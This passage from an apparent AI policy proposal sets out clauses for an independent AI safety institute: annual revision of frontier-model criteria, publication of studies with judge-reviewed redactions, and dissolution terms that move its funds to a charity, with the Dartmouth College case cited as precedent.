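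The criteria also need regular revision. A threshold based on computing power will miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less of it. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to review its definition of a frontier model every year from 2027, a sensible rule to copy.

> 5. Publication. The institute enters each study in a public register on the day the study begins, and publishes the results without asking permission. Within 14 days, a developer may ask a judge to remove a trade secret, and a public authority may ask the judge to remove instructions that would help someone cause serious harm. The institute always publishes its conclusions and says how far they depend on anything the judge removed.

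A training method may be worth billions of dollars to a rival, and even an entry in the register could reveal that a developer has a new model. The institute could register the question at once and add the model's name on release or after six months, whichever came first. A judge has less technical knowledge than either side and will sometimes redact too much or too little. But unlike a developer redacting a report on its own safety, the judge has nothing to gain from the result. The Six Cities case also shows that readers can accept a conclusion without seeing all the evidence if they trust the people who have seen it.

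> 6. Dissolution. A law that abolishes the institute takes effect one year after it passes. An independent charity holds the institute's savings in trust for research on AI safety. On dissolution, the charity also receives the institute's chips and unpublished results, and must publish the results subject to clause 5.

A later legislature could repeal this clause and abolish the institute on the same day. No wording can prevent that unless it is entrenched in a constitution. But the savings would be harder to take, because they would already belong to someone else. In 1819 the US Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not take over Dartmouth College, a private institution, by rewriting the college's charter. The court held that the charter was a contract, which the federal constitution protects from interference by the states. The ruling did not bind Congress, and states afterwards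 often reserved a power to amend the charters they granted. Still, taking a charity's property usually means a slow and public fight in court.

With enough savings to cover two years' costs, the researchers could move to the charity and continue their work using their own chips and open-weight models. But they would lose the right to examine the developers' models as soon as the repeal took effect.
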